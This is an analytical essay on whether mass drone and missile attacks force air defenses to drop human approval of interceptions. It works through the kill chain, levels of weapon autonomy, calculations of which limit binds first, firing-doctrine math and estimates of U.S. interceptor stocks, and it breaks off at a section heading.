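# Whether saturation attacks require removing human approval of interceptions

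## The claim and what an interception requires

Air defense means finding aircraft, missiles and drones on their way to a target and stopping them before they arrive. It has always been vulnerable to large attacks, because a defender has only so many radars, launchers and crews, and an attacker who sends enough weapons at once will get some through. Cheap drones have made such attacks much easier to attempt. In *Countering the Swarm*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) put the price of an Iranian Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000. The Shahed is a one-way attack drone, which flies a programmed route and explodes on arrival. It can carry up to 90 pounds for 1,600 miles.

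In much of today's air defense, a person has to approve a target, or a named group of targets, before the weapon fires. Many officers and firms believe that mass attacks leave no time for this human approval and that defensive weapons will have to fire without it. Skeptics reply that a defense usually runs short of interceptors, radar coverage or money before it runs short of decision time. The two sides often use the same words for different things, so it helps to start with what a crew does when a drone comes in.

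### One raid, step by step

On October 18, 2023, two one-way attack drones flew at al-Tanf Garrison, a U.S. base in southern Syria. The first hit the base, and the crew destroyed the second. Because there were only two drones, it is easy to see each step a defense has to complete. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

A sensor has to detect the drone, and soldiers who served in the region that winter called early detection their biggest obstacle. Most radars at the American bases there reached only four miles. The militias flew their drones low, sometimes under 100 feet and below the sightline of most radars, and sent some along the corridors that American aircraft used for landing. The drones navigated without emitting any radio signal that a listening post could detect. At its listed speed of 115 miles an hour, a Shahed-136 covers four miles in about two minutes. The best radar in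 the theater reached twelve miles, which allows a little over six minutes. The engagement window (the time between detecting an attacker and the last moment a useful shot can be launched) is shorter than the flight time, because the interceptor has to fly out too. Pettyjohn and Campbell put the time that crews behind a four-mile radar have for the whole sequence at under a minute.

Next the crew needs a track, a running record of the object's position, heading, height and speed that is accurate enough to aim by. Older radars in the region produced dozens of false tracks.

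The defense of al-Tanf broke down at identification. Standing procedure required the crew to see the object and confirm it was hostile before engaging, and by the time they had, it was too late. One soldier said of this rule that if you "wait to see" the drone on a camera, you would "see it all ..." Units in the region later switched to procedural identification, which let a crew treat an object as hostile without a camera image if it was flying toward the base, where no American aircraft was supposed to be, at the height and speed of a known attack drone.

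An officer in the base's operations center then picks a weapon for a track that the crew has judged hostile and approves the shot. Approval can be quick, but carrying it out was slow because operators had to work through as many as 14 menus and clicks on radar software from the 1990s before an interceptor could launch.

After the interceptor flies, the crew checks whether the drone has gone down. If time remains, they can fire again, a practice known as shoot-look-shoot. If they expect no time to check and fire again, they can use more ammunition to save time, firing two interceptors at once, as the U.S. Navy does with about two rounds for each incoming missile.

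A person approves an interception at one point in the chain but works at nearly all of them, sorting tracks, watching cameras, choosing weapons and clicking through menus. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the whole manual process had to fit into 30 seconds to two minutes. Approval time, the seconds that one consent takes, is only part of that total, so people who attribute all of it to human approval are overstating the delay. If the Army had removed the officer's consent at al-Tanf but kept the camera rule, the first drone would probably still have got through. The units instead changed the camera rule and kept the officer's consent.

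(The word has an administrative sense too. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported. That memo concerns permission to buy, field and use the equipment, which can take far longer than any raid. An operator's consent to a shot is another thing.)

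### Four arrangements of control

A crew and its weapon can divide the decision in four ways.

1. Approval of each target. The weapon fires at nothing until a person has consented to that particular target.
2. Approval of a group. A person consents once to a named set, for instance five tracks coming in together from the north, and the system works through them.
3. Supervised automatic mode. The weapon selects and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
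4. Automatic firing with nobody watching. Someone switches the weapon on and it does the rest.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes three Pentagon classes that cover the same modes of control. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, so this class covers both kinds of approval. An "operator-supervised" weapon corresponds to supervised automatic mode, and an "autonomous" weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention.

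Group approval is the hardest of these categories to define. The Pentagon's examples are fairly narrow ("a particular formation of enemy tanks"), but its policy does not specify how narrow a group has to be. A Just Security article raises the question of whether a drone swarm sent against a tank formation may attack the tanks one by one if they scatter before it arrives. A similar question arises in base defense when a sixth drone joins the five that an officer approved for interception. An officer who approves all interceptions in the northern sector for the next two minutes has come very close to using supervised automatic mode, though the equipment may still log the engagement as approved.

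The hardware also does not determine whether an operator must approve each engagement or only supervise. Anduril's Altius drone can recognize and track targets by itself, and the company markets it with an operator supervising. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each engagement. Many arguments about whether to build automatic defenses are really about which setting a commander will allow.

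"Removing approval" can mean supervised automatic mode or automatic firing with nobody watching, and people who use the phrase often do not say which they mean. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, since replaced, already allowed supervised automatic mode for defending manned bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". People who oppose unattended weapons may not object to this mode. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, defends keeping a human "on the loop", which usually means supervising the weapon rather than approving every shot.

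The main difference between approval and supervision is what happens when the person doesn't act in time. A weapon that requires approval doesn't fire and the drone flies on, whereas a supervised weapon fires at whatever target it has selected. A supervisor still needs time to notice a mistake and stop it, so a raid too fast for approval may also be too fast for a useful veto. In that case, supervised automatic mode becomes more like unattended automatic mode.

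### The argument for removing approval

Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey, then head of the U.S. Army Space and Missile Defense Command, made the military version of this claim at a symposium in Huntsville, Alabama, in August 2025. According to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, he expected enemy swarms to grow large enough to overwhelm current defenses before long, and he noted that Russia was adding autonomy to its drones to evade them. He wanted a system that could tell threats apart, identify them positively and "auto-select the right interceptor". "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. The reporter took this to mean weapons that can shoot without involving a human, but Gainey's quoted words would also fit a system that picks the interceptor and then waits for human approval. The Navy's Phalanx gun already finds and shoots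 at fast incoming objects without such approval.

An essay on oversight in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, gives a more general theory. The essayist divides any fight into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Software can shrink the first two steps almost to nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. An enemy who leaves the person out can complete the cycle orders of magnitude faster.

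The essayist then argues that a reviewer who redoes the machine's work defeats much of the purpose of having the machine, but that there is much less reason to have a reviewer who doesn't. Under pressure, reviewers end up just signing off, which delays the defender without making the decision safer. The essay's military example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. According to the reporting the essay draws on, lower-level operators approved strikes too quickly to check them.

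In air defense, the argument for removing human approval is roughly as follows. Sensor range and the attacker's speed fix the engagement window. A crew that approves targets one at a time can approve only so many per minute, even with training. Drones are cheap, so the attacker can keep adding them until the window holds more targets than the crew can approve. Past that point, every additional drone is a leaker, one that gets past the defenses, and the crew's approvals are too rushed to catch errors. Pettyjohn and Campbell, who don't favor any single fix, think the Army's "sequential, manual, one-at-a-time process" will fail against larger attacks. Missiles leave crews even less time. The commander of the destroyer USS Carney said that many of its engagements in the Red Sea lasted 9 to 20 seconds from start to finish.

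I would not lean too hard on the Cipher Brief essay here, and its own text gives some of the reasons.

The essayist starts from computer security, calls weapons the harder case, grants that reviewers do catch errors in some settings, and admits that for most autonomous systems nobody has yet built up the evidence that would justify trusting them. The analogy between computer security and drone defense is also imperfect. Attacks on computers get faster every year, but a Shahed still flies at 115 miles an hour, and a person can keep up with one of them. The number arriving together is growing, so for drones the argument depends on how quickly people can approve interceptions and has little to do with human reflexes. The officer at a base may also know something the machine does not, such as whether a friendly aircraft is due in the landing corridor, so even a short check can add information.

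### The skeptical reply

The skeptical case has three premises, and different officers, analysts and companies hold each one. None of them makes the whole case, and some favor more automation anyway.

One premise is that a defense reaches some other limit before it runs out of time to approve interceptions. The limit it reaches first is the binding limit, and relaxing any other stops no more attackers. Possible limits include magazine depth (the interceptors ready to fire, plus those the crew can reload in time), sensor coverage, and fire channels, the radar and guidance capacity needed to steer an interceptor to one target. Some unlikely sources support this premise. Gainey, in Defense One's paraphrase, thought it more important to bring more sensors, intelligence and people to the mission than to rely on automatic weapons alone. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that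 Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, told a panel that commanders on the ground worry about their magazines, a worry that his company's anti-drone microwave weapons address. Hiatt also wants people to end up outside the loop, so he accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion that skeptics draw from it.

Lt. Gen. Joseph Jarrard, deputy commander of U.S. Northern Command, seems to give the skeptics stronger but limited support. Asked in August 2026 whether he could defend against a drone swarm launched inside the United States, he said no. According to Altman's (2026) *U.S. Not Prepared To Handle Drone Attack From Inside Homeland*, he explained, "We don't have the sensors," and called detection the biggest issue. The question had combined sensors, authorities and decision-making speed, according to 256 Today's *‘We are ill-equipped’*, so only his explanation helps the skeptics.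 He was also describing places with few defenses of any kind. At a base with good radar and full launchers, human approval could still be the binding limit.

Skeptics also need to show that a defense can recover the time approval takes in other ways: by seeing the drone earlier, identifying it by procedure, cutting menus, approving groups, or adding operators. Pettyjohn and Campbell call for longer-range sensors, faster identification and a single interface. But they also want artificial intelligence to speed up both identification and engagement, and they do not argue for keeping a person's consent to each shot. The U.S. Army's *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* likewise proposes better software to get more out of the sensors and weapons that units already have. Neither work shows how large a raid can get before such savings are no longer enough. Halving the time per target doubles the number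 of drones a crew can handle, but an attacker with cheap drones may double the size of the raid.

The last premise is that the benefits of human approval outweigh its drawbacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls human judgment essential for compliance with the laws of war, but it was reviewing U.S. policy on autonomous weapons as a whole, where the target may be a person. When the intended target is an unmanned drone, the concern is mainly that the track could turn out to be an airliner or a friendly jet. Such mistakes do happen, as when the Navy lost an F/A-18 to friendly fire during the Red Sea campaign. Whether approval prevents enough of them to make up for the attacking weapons it lets through is an empirical question that the legal argument cannot settle.

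The premises depend on one another. If something else limits the defense, human approval lets no additional attackers through, and even a small benefit justifies keeping it. But with enough interceptors, the approval rate may become the next limit. AeroVironment, a drone maker promoting its own distributed defense, lists both limited weapons before reload and limited operator bandwidth as constraints on a single defended site. Microwave weapons, which use no interceptors and can drop many small drones at once, could make approval more or less of a constraint. They remove the magazine limit, but they also let one approval cover a whole cluster of drones.

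### Saturation and exhaustion

Saturation means that more attackers arrive at once than the defense can engage in the time it has. Exhaustion means that the defense uses up its interceptors over hours, days or weeks. Human approval is directly relevant to saturation but has almost nothing to do with exhaustion, since an automatic weapon empties its launcher at least as fast as a supervised crew does.

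People on both sides confuse exhausting the supply of interceptors with running out of time to approve their use. Defense One's report of Gainey's speech includes both his warning about overwhelming swarms and the observation that U.S. forces can handle the present volume of threats but increasingly use expensive missiles to do so. Using expensive missiles is a sign of exhaustion, and firing them without approval would save none. Skeptics make the opposite mistake when they cite empty stockpiles as proof that crews had plenty of time to decide. The FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025), a chapter on the American defense of Israel, lists the magazine depth to sustain combat for months among the needs of missile defense. That need is compatible with a crew having far too little time to decide during a single night's attack.

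The Red Sea campaign shows that attackers can exhaust a defender's interceptors without saturating its defenses. Early in that campaign the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking shipping there, sent one or two drones at a time, and the ships could often deal with them singly. The Navy's stocks of interceptors still fell to a level that its secretary called "dangerously low". Pettyjohn and Campbell read this as a deliberate strategy of wearing the defenders down until low stocks, or a rush against depleted ships, let a weapon through. On that reading, exhaustion makes saturation easier, because nine attackers are enough to overwhelm a ship with eight interceptors left, however quickly its crew approves each interception.

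## Calculating which limit is reached first

Most raids are harder to predict than a raid of nine attackers against eight interceptors. Whether the crew, the launcher or the radar reaches its limit first depends on eight or nine numbers, and a modest change in one of them can alter the answer.

### The engagement window

Take one attacker flying straight at a base. The defenders detect it at some distance, their detection range. They also have a keep-out distance, the nearest point at which an interception still does them any good, because a drone that blows up over the barracks has more or less done its job. The attacker's speed turns the distance between those points into time, and the interceptor's own flight comes off that:

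*engagement window = (detection range − keep-out distance) ÷ attacker speed − interceptor flight time*

A Shahed-136 flying at 185 km/h (115 mph) covers a kilometer in about 19.5 seconds. If the keep-out distance is 1 km, a drone detected by radar at 4 miles (6.4 km) has 5.4 km to fly before reaching it, which takes about 106 seconds. An interceptor that needs 10 seconds to get there must therefore launch within about 95 seconds of detection. With a 12-mile radar, the window is about 345 seconds.

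These figures are generous. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that crews using a 4-mile radar have less than a minute, and the formula gives about 56 seconds if the keep-out distance is 2 km and the interceptor takes 30 seconds. The formula also counts time from when the crew has a usable track, so any time they spend weeding out false tracks shortens the window.

### Four limits

Within that window, the defense can stop no more attackers than the smallest of four numbers:

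1. the attackers it detects in time;
2. its ready interceptors, divided by the shots it fires at each target;
3. its fire channels, times the engagements each channel can complete in the window;
4. its operators, times the approvals each can give in the window.

The defense reaches the smallest limit first. The comparison assumes that the steps overlap, so an operator can approve intercepting the fifth drone while interceptors are still flying toward the second. For now, it also assumes that every drone the defense engages is stopped.

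### A raid worked through

Suppose 60 drones enter radar coverage together and the radar detects all of them. One operator takes 20 seconds per approval. The launcher holds 16 ready interceptors, and the crew fires two at each drone. Each drone occupies one of the four fire channels for 30 seconds. These inputs are assumptions, chosen to be round and plausible, and don't describe a real base.

With the 4-mile radar, the operator has time for four approvals in 95 seconds. The magazine could cover eight drones and the channels twelve, so approval is the first limit reached, and half the interceptors are still in the launcher when the window closes. With the 12-mile radar, the same operator has time for 17 approvals and the channels for 44 engagements, but the launcher is empty after eight drones. The table also shows the results with a second operator, with no approval step, and with 60 cheap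 interceptors instead of the 16.

| Radar | Ready interceptors | Approvals, one operator | Magazine limit | Channel limit | Stopped, one operator | Stopped, two operators | Stopped, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 miles | 16 | 17 | 8 | 44 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 miles | 60 | 4 | 30 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 miles | 60 | 17 | 30 | 44 | 17 | 30 | 30 |

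With the short radar, approval is the first limit reached, though with 16 interceptors, adding a second operator stops as many drones as removing approval. With the long radar and 16 interceptors, the magazine is the limit, so removing approval stops no additional drones. Switching to cheap interceptors then makes approval the limit again, at 17 drones. A second operator raises the crew's capacity to 34, and the magazine becomes the limit again at 30.

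Pettyjohn and Campbell want the Pentagon to buy large stockpiles of low-cost interceptors. If it does so without also extending radar range or training more operators, drones will more often get through because interceptions need human approval.

The result depends heavily on the 20-second approval time. With the short radar and 16 interceptors, approval stops being the binding limit once the operator can do it in just under 12 seconds. With the long radar, it becomes the limit only if it takes longer than about 43 seconds. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the whole manual process takes 30 seconds to two minutes. If one person had to do all of it for each drone in turn, that person could handle three drones with the short radar if each took 30 seconds, and none if each took two minutes. With the long radar, the figures would be eleven and two. The person would then be the bottleneck in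 most of these cases, though approval takes up only part of that time.

Changing the other inputs moves the answer around too:

- One operator and the 16-interceptor magazine run out together, at eight drones, if the radar detects the raid at about 6 miles.
- If the drones fly twice as fast, the operator has time for only two approvals behind the short radar and eight behind the long one.
- A base with a single fire channel and a short radar can engage three drones, fewer than its operator can approve.
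- If the raid comes in so low that the radar picks up only two of the drones in time, the defense stops two, whatever the crew and the launcher could have done.
- If one consent covers five drones, the operator can clear 20 in the short window, and approval no longer binds in any row of the table.

The calculation also assumes that the interceptors can reach as far as the radar. When the radar reaches farther, the crew can approve targets before they come within range and fire once they do, so a long-range radar paired with a short-range gun leaves plenty of time for approval but little for shooting. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) shows how abruptly this problem can appear in a simulation of one swarm defending against another. Below a certain weapons range, the attacking swarm became, in effect, 10 to 100 times larger, although every function governing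 the weapons in the model was smooth. The threshold applies only to that scenario, but it illustrates how a defense can fail because its weapons' range is too short, even when the crew could approve more interceptions and the magazine still holds interceptors.

### Approval time and approval rate

The table measures operators by how many approvals they can give in a window, not by how long each approval takes. One operator who takes 20 seconds per approval can give three a minute, and two can give six, but each approval still takes 20 seconds. This delay hardly matters against slow drones, but against a single fast missile only approval time matters, and adding operators doesn't shorten it.

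Because the earth curves, a ship's radar won't detect a missile flying a few meters above the sea until it is about 25 km away. The keep-out distance is still 1 km, but the 10 seconds now covers launching the interceptor and turning it toward the missile as well as its flight. A subsonic missile at 300 meters a second covers the remaining 24 km in 80 seconds, which leaves a window of 70 seconds for approval. One operator can approve interceptions of three such missiles in that time, so three operators can handle eight that arrive together. A supersonic missile at 1,000 meters a second leaves a window of 14 seconds, which is too short for a 20-second approval however many operators there are. Halving the interceptor's allowance to 5 seconds would lengthen the window only to 19 seconds.

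The crew can keep human approval against the supersonic missile by approving interceptions much faster or by detecting the missile sooner, perhaps from an aircraft. Alternatively, the commander can approve a group of targets in advance, such as anything approaching from a given bearing at a given speed.

*Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship* (Andrews, Artelt et al., 2009), a Naval Postgraduate School master's project by engineers from U.S. Navy laboratories, tried to work out how short the approval would have to be. The engineers assumed that a ship first notices a missile when the missile's homing radar switches on, about 10 miles out. The missile then arrives in 59 seconds at Mach 0.8, 32 at Mach 1.5 and 16 at Mach 3. To beat the fastest one, they set a limit of 14 seconds for the ship's whole response, and a stricter goal of 12.

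They then estimated how long a person would take at each level of automation. Someone working without help from the computer would typically need 30 seconds. Choosing from a full list of options would take 15 seconds, judging a single suggestion would take 8, and consenting to a shot the computer was ready to carry out would take 6. A person who could only veto would get 4 seconds. They used these delays in a simulation in which missiles arrived two, four or seven at a time and the ship defended itself with a jamming system.

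| Typical human delay | Average response, two missiles at a time | Average response, seven at a time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5 s | 10.3 s |
| 4 s | 9.7 s | 11.1 s |
| 6 s | 11.0 s | 15.1 s |
| 8 s | 12.4 s | 13.4 s |
| 10 s | 13.7 s | 17.0 s |
| 30 s | 27.0 s | 28.3 s |

Andrews and colleagues recommended keeping the person's delay to 8 seconds or less in light and moderate attacks, and giving the person only about 4 seconds to veto an interception in heavy ones. This is the most direct published support for the claim that approval takes too long, and it is hard to dispute for a Mach 3 missile detected at 10 miles. But the human delays were the group's own estimates, and the simulation was noisy. In the heavy attack, a 6-second delay produced worse results than an 8-second one, which the delay itself cannot explain. The group attributed this to abnormally long charging times in the jamming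 system.

A more serious gap is that missiles never queue for the simulated person's approval. In the light attack, the delay adds to the response time, as it should. But suppose seven missiles arrive together and each takes the person 23 seconds on average (the mean of the "30-second" setting). If one person handled them in turn, each decision would come after about 90 seconds on average, including the wait. The simulation gave 28. In effect, every missile had its own decision maker. So the project is informative about approval time but leaves out the approval rate, which a mass attack would strain.

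In the group's larger simulation, which added interceptors, the average response took 46 seconds with no human delay, more than three times the limit, and 60 seconds with the longest delay. In every run, interceptors hit 70 percent of the time and jamming worked on about 76 percent of targets, because each engagement's success was drawn at random with fixed odds, however close the missile had come. The simulation therefore can't show whether waiting for human approval would let a missile through.

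### Time that saves interceptors

The four limits in the table aren't independent. The magazine limit depends on how many shots the crew fires at each target, which depends on how much time they have. This dependence is a good objection to the skeptical case.

The two shots per target in the worked raid come from a standard calculation. Warrior Maven's *Navy develops mathematical formula to intercept enemy missile attacks at sea*, an article on a trade site, gives the usual version. If one interceptor hits 80 percent of the time and the defenders want to be 95 percent sure of a hit, they need 1.86 shots, so they fire two. Both miss 4 percent of the time if the misses are independent. Against 100 targets, firing two at once at each target uses 200 interceptors and lets four attackers through on average.

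With shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires one interceptor at each of the 100 targets and 20 of the targets survive. They fire once more at those 20, and four get through, so they have used 120 interceptors for the same result. Atkinson and Kress's *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* gives the general formulas. The chance that a target leaks is (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that one interceptor hits and N is the total number of shots planned for it. Grouping those shots differently doesn't change leakage, but it does change the expected number of interceptors used, because the crew fires each later group only if every earlier shot missed. For two shots, looking in between saves an average of p interceptors per target, so it saves more when the interceptor is more likely to hit.

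At an 80 percent hit chance, the formulas give the following for 100 targets.

| Firing plan | Interceptors used | Leakers |
|---|---|---|
| two at once | 200 | 4 |
| one, look, one | 120 | 4 |
| two, look, one | 204 | 0.8 |
| one, look, two | 140 | 0.8 |
| one, look, one, look, one | 124 | 0.8 |

In *Optimizing VLS Firing Policy*, Templin (2021) proved that, for a single type of interceptor, the sequence that uses the fewest interceptors never fires a larger group before a smaller one. The last three rows agree with this result. Templin, whose thesis Atkinson and Kress advised, also found that the main way to save interceptors is to fit more chances to fire into each engagement.

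*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models the same trade-off for a group of attackers. The defender fires a fixed number of shots per round, learns which attackers survived only when the round ends, and must finish by a deadline. With four attackers and eight interceptors that each hit 80 percent of the time, a defender with time for one round fires two at each attacker and has an 85 percent chance of stopping all four. If there is time for two rounds of four shots, with the second spread over the survivors, the chance rises to about 98 percent and the defender uses about 6.4 interceptors on average. Under these rules, an approval delay that takes away a round makes the defender use more interceptors and lowers its chance of stopping every attacker.

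Slow approval may be part of the reason a launcher runs empty, so the skeptics' point that the magazine runs out first doesn't show that approval is irrelevant. A crew that uses up its window on approvals has to fire interceptors in pairs, while an automatic weapon can use the time it gains to fire one and check the result before firing again. At an 80 percent hit chance, firing in pairs uses 800 more interceptors over a campaign of 1,000 targets, and Atkinson and Kress put the price of one at $2 million to $10 million.

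In the worked raid with the 4-mile radar, one operator could approve the interception of four drones. Removing approval raised that to eight when the weapon fired interceptors in pairs. If it instead fires one, checks the result, and fires again only when necessary, it can deal with about ten drones using 14 of its 16 interceptors. This assumes that the 30 seconds on each fire channel cover both the interceptor's flight and the check. The last two drones would each get a pair, since there would be no time for a second try.

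Skeptics can reply that approval is only one of several things that take time, and that crews can save time elsewhere. Templin's list of ways to gain firing opportunities includes earlier detection, faster checks on whether a shot worked, and faster interceptors that can also engage closer in. With the 12-mile radar, shoot-look-shoot makes the 16 interceptors enough for about 13 drones. One operator needs 260 seconds to approve 13, which leaves about 85 seconds for the last drone's first shot, the look and a second shot. Removing approval would save no interceptors in this case, because the crew already has time to look before firing again.

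The extra radar range the skeptics need depends on the target. For a Shahed, one more kilometer of detection gives time for roughly one more 20-second approval. A single operator facing eight drones therefore needs about 8 km more, which a better radar can supply. Thirty drones would require 30 km more, bringing the total range near or beyond the farthest that a ground radar on a mast can detect anything flying at 100 feet. At that point, it is cheaper to add a second operator or let one approval cover several drones. For the missiles, gaining 20 seconds takes another 6 km at subsonic speed and 20 km at 1,000 meters a second. Both distances lie over the horizon, so the ship would need a sensor on an aircraft. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that such a sensor can detect targets farther away than one on the ground because terrain doesn't block it.

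The supersonic missile also weakens the objection, though. Suppose the ship's interceptor averages 800 meters a second and fires automatically the moment the radar detects the missile. The two meet after about 14 seconds, just as the window closes. Even without human approval, the ship has no time to see whether one interceptor hits before firing another, so it has to fire both at once. The argument that faster approval saves interceptors therefore applies mainly to targets that are slow enough for a second shot but so numerous or close that approvals use up the time for it. Large drone raids against short-range radars are a good example.

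The crew can also fire one interceptor per drone instead of two. Hong (2026) proves in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that a defender firing a single salvo, with no time to check the results and fire again, should spread interceptors as evenly as possible. If there are fewer interceptors than attackers, each attacker should get at most one. Against 16 drones with 16 interceptors, firing one at each lets about three through on average, while firing pairs at eight and ignoring the rest lets more than eight through. The magazine limit of eight in the worked raid therefore depends partly on tactics. But firing at all 16 drones takes 16 approvals, which use 320 of the 345 seconds that the long radar provides.

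In Hong's work, about seven of the 16 drones get through if the defenders pick targets at random instead of spreading their fire, because several interceptors go to some drones and none to others. Two operators who can't see each other's choices would also sometimes pick the same drone, so the doubling in the table would overstate what the second operator adds.

These calculations favor the defender in two ways. First, Atkinson and Kress assume that the crew always knows whether an interceptor has hit, which they consider reasonable for interceptors but not for jamming, since a jammed drone may fly on for a while. Second, the 4 percent figure holds only if misses are independent. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) makes the same assumption explicit in discussing the American system against long-range missiles, whose claimed effectiveness in the "high 90s" relied on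 firing four interceptors at each target. A decoy or software fault that defeats one interceptor may well defeat the next three. Checking the result of each shot helps here, because a crew that sees a miss can switch to a different weapon.

### How published models treat the person

Most published models of air defense leave out human approval. Atkinson and Kress work from the number of attackers, the stock of interceptors, the hit chance, and the number of opportunities to fire. Approval could enter their model only by reducing the number of opportunities. Templin's thesis includes the time it takes to check whether a shot worked, but its list of constraints omits the time it takes to decide to fire. Approval is left out partly because of a division of labor. Operations researchers have studied shoot-look-shoot for more than fifty years as a problem of how best to use information about which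 targets survive. Glazebrook and Washburn (2004) frame it this way in their review, *Shoot-Look-Shoot*.

Queueing models come closer because they account for waiting. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (Ma, Wu and Liu, 2022) treats a ship as a service desk and incoming missiles as customers. A missile gets through if it would have to wait longer than it takes to fly through the ship's interception range. In the paper's experiments, each ship has seven fire units that take an average of 60 seconds per missile, so the ship can handle one missile about every 8.6 seconds. Missiles arrive from each direction every 8 to 10 seconds, so a ship guarding one direction alone is close to saturation. The model includes no ammunition limit and no human operator. If someone had to approve each interception and took 20 seconds to do so, a ship facing a missile every 9 seconds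 would need at least three people approving interceptions to keep up.

The same mathematics applies to an operator. Suppose Shaheds arrive in a long stream at random intervals, one every 25 seconds on average, and a single operator takes 20 seconds on average to approve each interception. Although the operator works faster than the average arrival rate, some drones arrive close together and have to wait. The chance that a drone's approval isn't finished within the window T is e^(−(μ − λ)T), where μ is the approval rate and λ the arrival rate. With the 4-mile radar's 95-second window, that chance is about 38 percent. It falls to about 3 percent with the 12-mile radar's 345 seconds, and to between 1 and 2 percent with the 4-mile radar and a second operator.

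The formula somewhat overstates the losses because it assumes the operator keeps spending time on drones that have already got through. Even so, it shows that a crew can be fast enough on average and still miss many drones, and that either more range or one more person largely fixes this problem. The formula also leaves out the launcher's limited supply of interceptors. Sixteen interceptors fired in pairs would last about 200 seconds against this stream, after which the approval queue would no longer matter.

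The salvo model, which Hughes published in 1995 and naval analysts still use, is simpler. *salvo combat model* (2020), a blog summary, lists its terms, which include each ship's offensive firepower (the number of accurate missiles it fires per salvo) and defensive firepower (the number of incoming missiles it can stop). If four attackers fire four missiles each at two ships that can each stop six, four missiles get through. If the attackers had fired 12 in total, none would have. The model combines everything that affects a ship's defense, from radar to crew to magazine, into one number, so a slow approval would show up only as a lower number. The model shows why saturation is abrupt but can't identify what caused it.

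Recent work on swarms tends to find the same kind of sharp threshold. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) models 50 attackers against 1 to 70 defenders and finds a "critical defender count" at which the predicted loss of the protected target drops steeply toward zero. The count depends on the attrition model. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) caps the number of engagements per decision period at the number of defenders or the number of attackers left, whichever is smaller, and multiplies it by an "execution efficiency", the fraction of possible engagements that the defense actually carries out. Waiting for human approval could lower that fraction, but so could a jammed launcher or a lost track.

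*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes software that ranks which drones to shoot first and an operator who approves or changes the ranking. Automation used this way would shorten approval time while keeping human consent. Including it in the four-limit comparison would require knowing how many seconds the operator's check takes.

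*Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (Berman, 2006) combines limited time, limited munitions, and an operator who needs time to decide. It models aircraft hunting for targets on the ground, so none of its numbers transfer to air defense. But its operator classifies targets more accurately the longer he looks, until extra time adds little, and experts and novices differ. In the worked raid, cutting approval from 20 seconds to 10 appeared to more than double the number of drones an operator could handle behind a short-range radar, with no drawback. With an operator like Berman's, some of those additional approvals would be mistakes.

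## Interceptor stocks, production and cost in the wars of 2025 and 2026

The worked raid used an invented figure of 16 interceptors for the launcher. Real American stocks are secret, but two wars with Iran have given analysts a lot of evidence for estimating them. The first lasted twelve days in June 2025, and the second, longer war began on February 28, 2026. Skeptics who say that defenses run out of interceptors first usually have these wars in mind.

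Most of the public estimates come from Mark Cancian and Chris Park at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The estimates cover four main interceptors. The ground-launched Patriot can hit aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), also ground-launched, stops ballistic missiles at longer range and greater height. Ships carry the SM-3 for ballistic missiles and the SM-6 mainly for aircraft and cruise missiles.

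### What the two wars used up

In June 2025, U.S. forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and around 80 SM-3s, according to CSIS's April 2026 report *Last Rounds?*. An analyst interviewed on the public radio station WNIN (2026) said the THAAD interceptors fired were a quarter of the U.S. stock. A THAAD battery holds 48 interceptors, so 150 would have filled three batteries.

The 2026 war used more interceptors of every type than the 2025 war. The table gives estimates of how many were used in the 39 days before the April 8 ceasefire and how many remained afterwards.

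| Interceptor | Stock before the 2026 war | Used in the 39 days | Estimated stock left | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Back to pre-war level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3) | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 759–827 (late July) | 3,203 | mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | 360, later revised to 452 | 190–290, later revised down | 234–278 (late July) | 857 | end of 2029 |
| SM-6 | 1,160 | 190–370 | 790–970 (April) | 540 | early 2029 |
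| SM-3 | 410 | 130–250 | 160–280 (April) | 214 | early 2029 |

The first two columns give CSIS's April estimates, which Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026) lists by type. The July figures come from a CSIS update that Korte reported in the newspaper Stars and Stripes, and the April remainders are calculated by subtraction. The requests and recovery dates come from Park's May study, *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The study also cites a CNN report that the Navy's actual use of SM-3s and SM-6s was close to the bottom of the April ranges, because its ships were mostly too far from the Gulf to help defend it.

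Fighting resumed in the summer at a lower rate. It raised the share of Patriots used from about 55 to about 65 percent, as ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reported, while the THAAD stock stayed level. When CSIS published another update on November 10, U.S. forces had used about two-thirds of the pre-war Patriots and around half of the THAADs, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

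### Counting a secret stockpile

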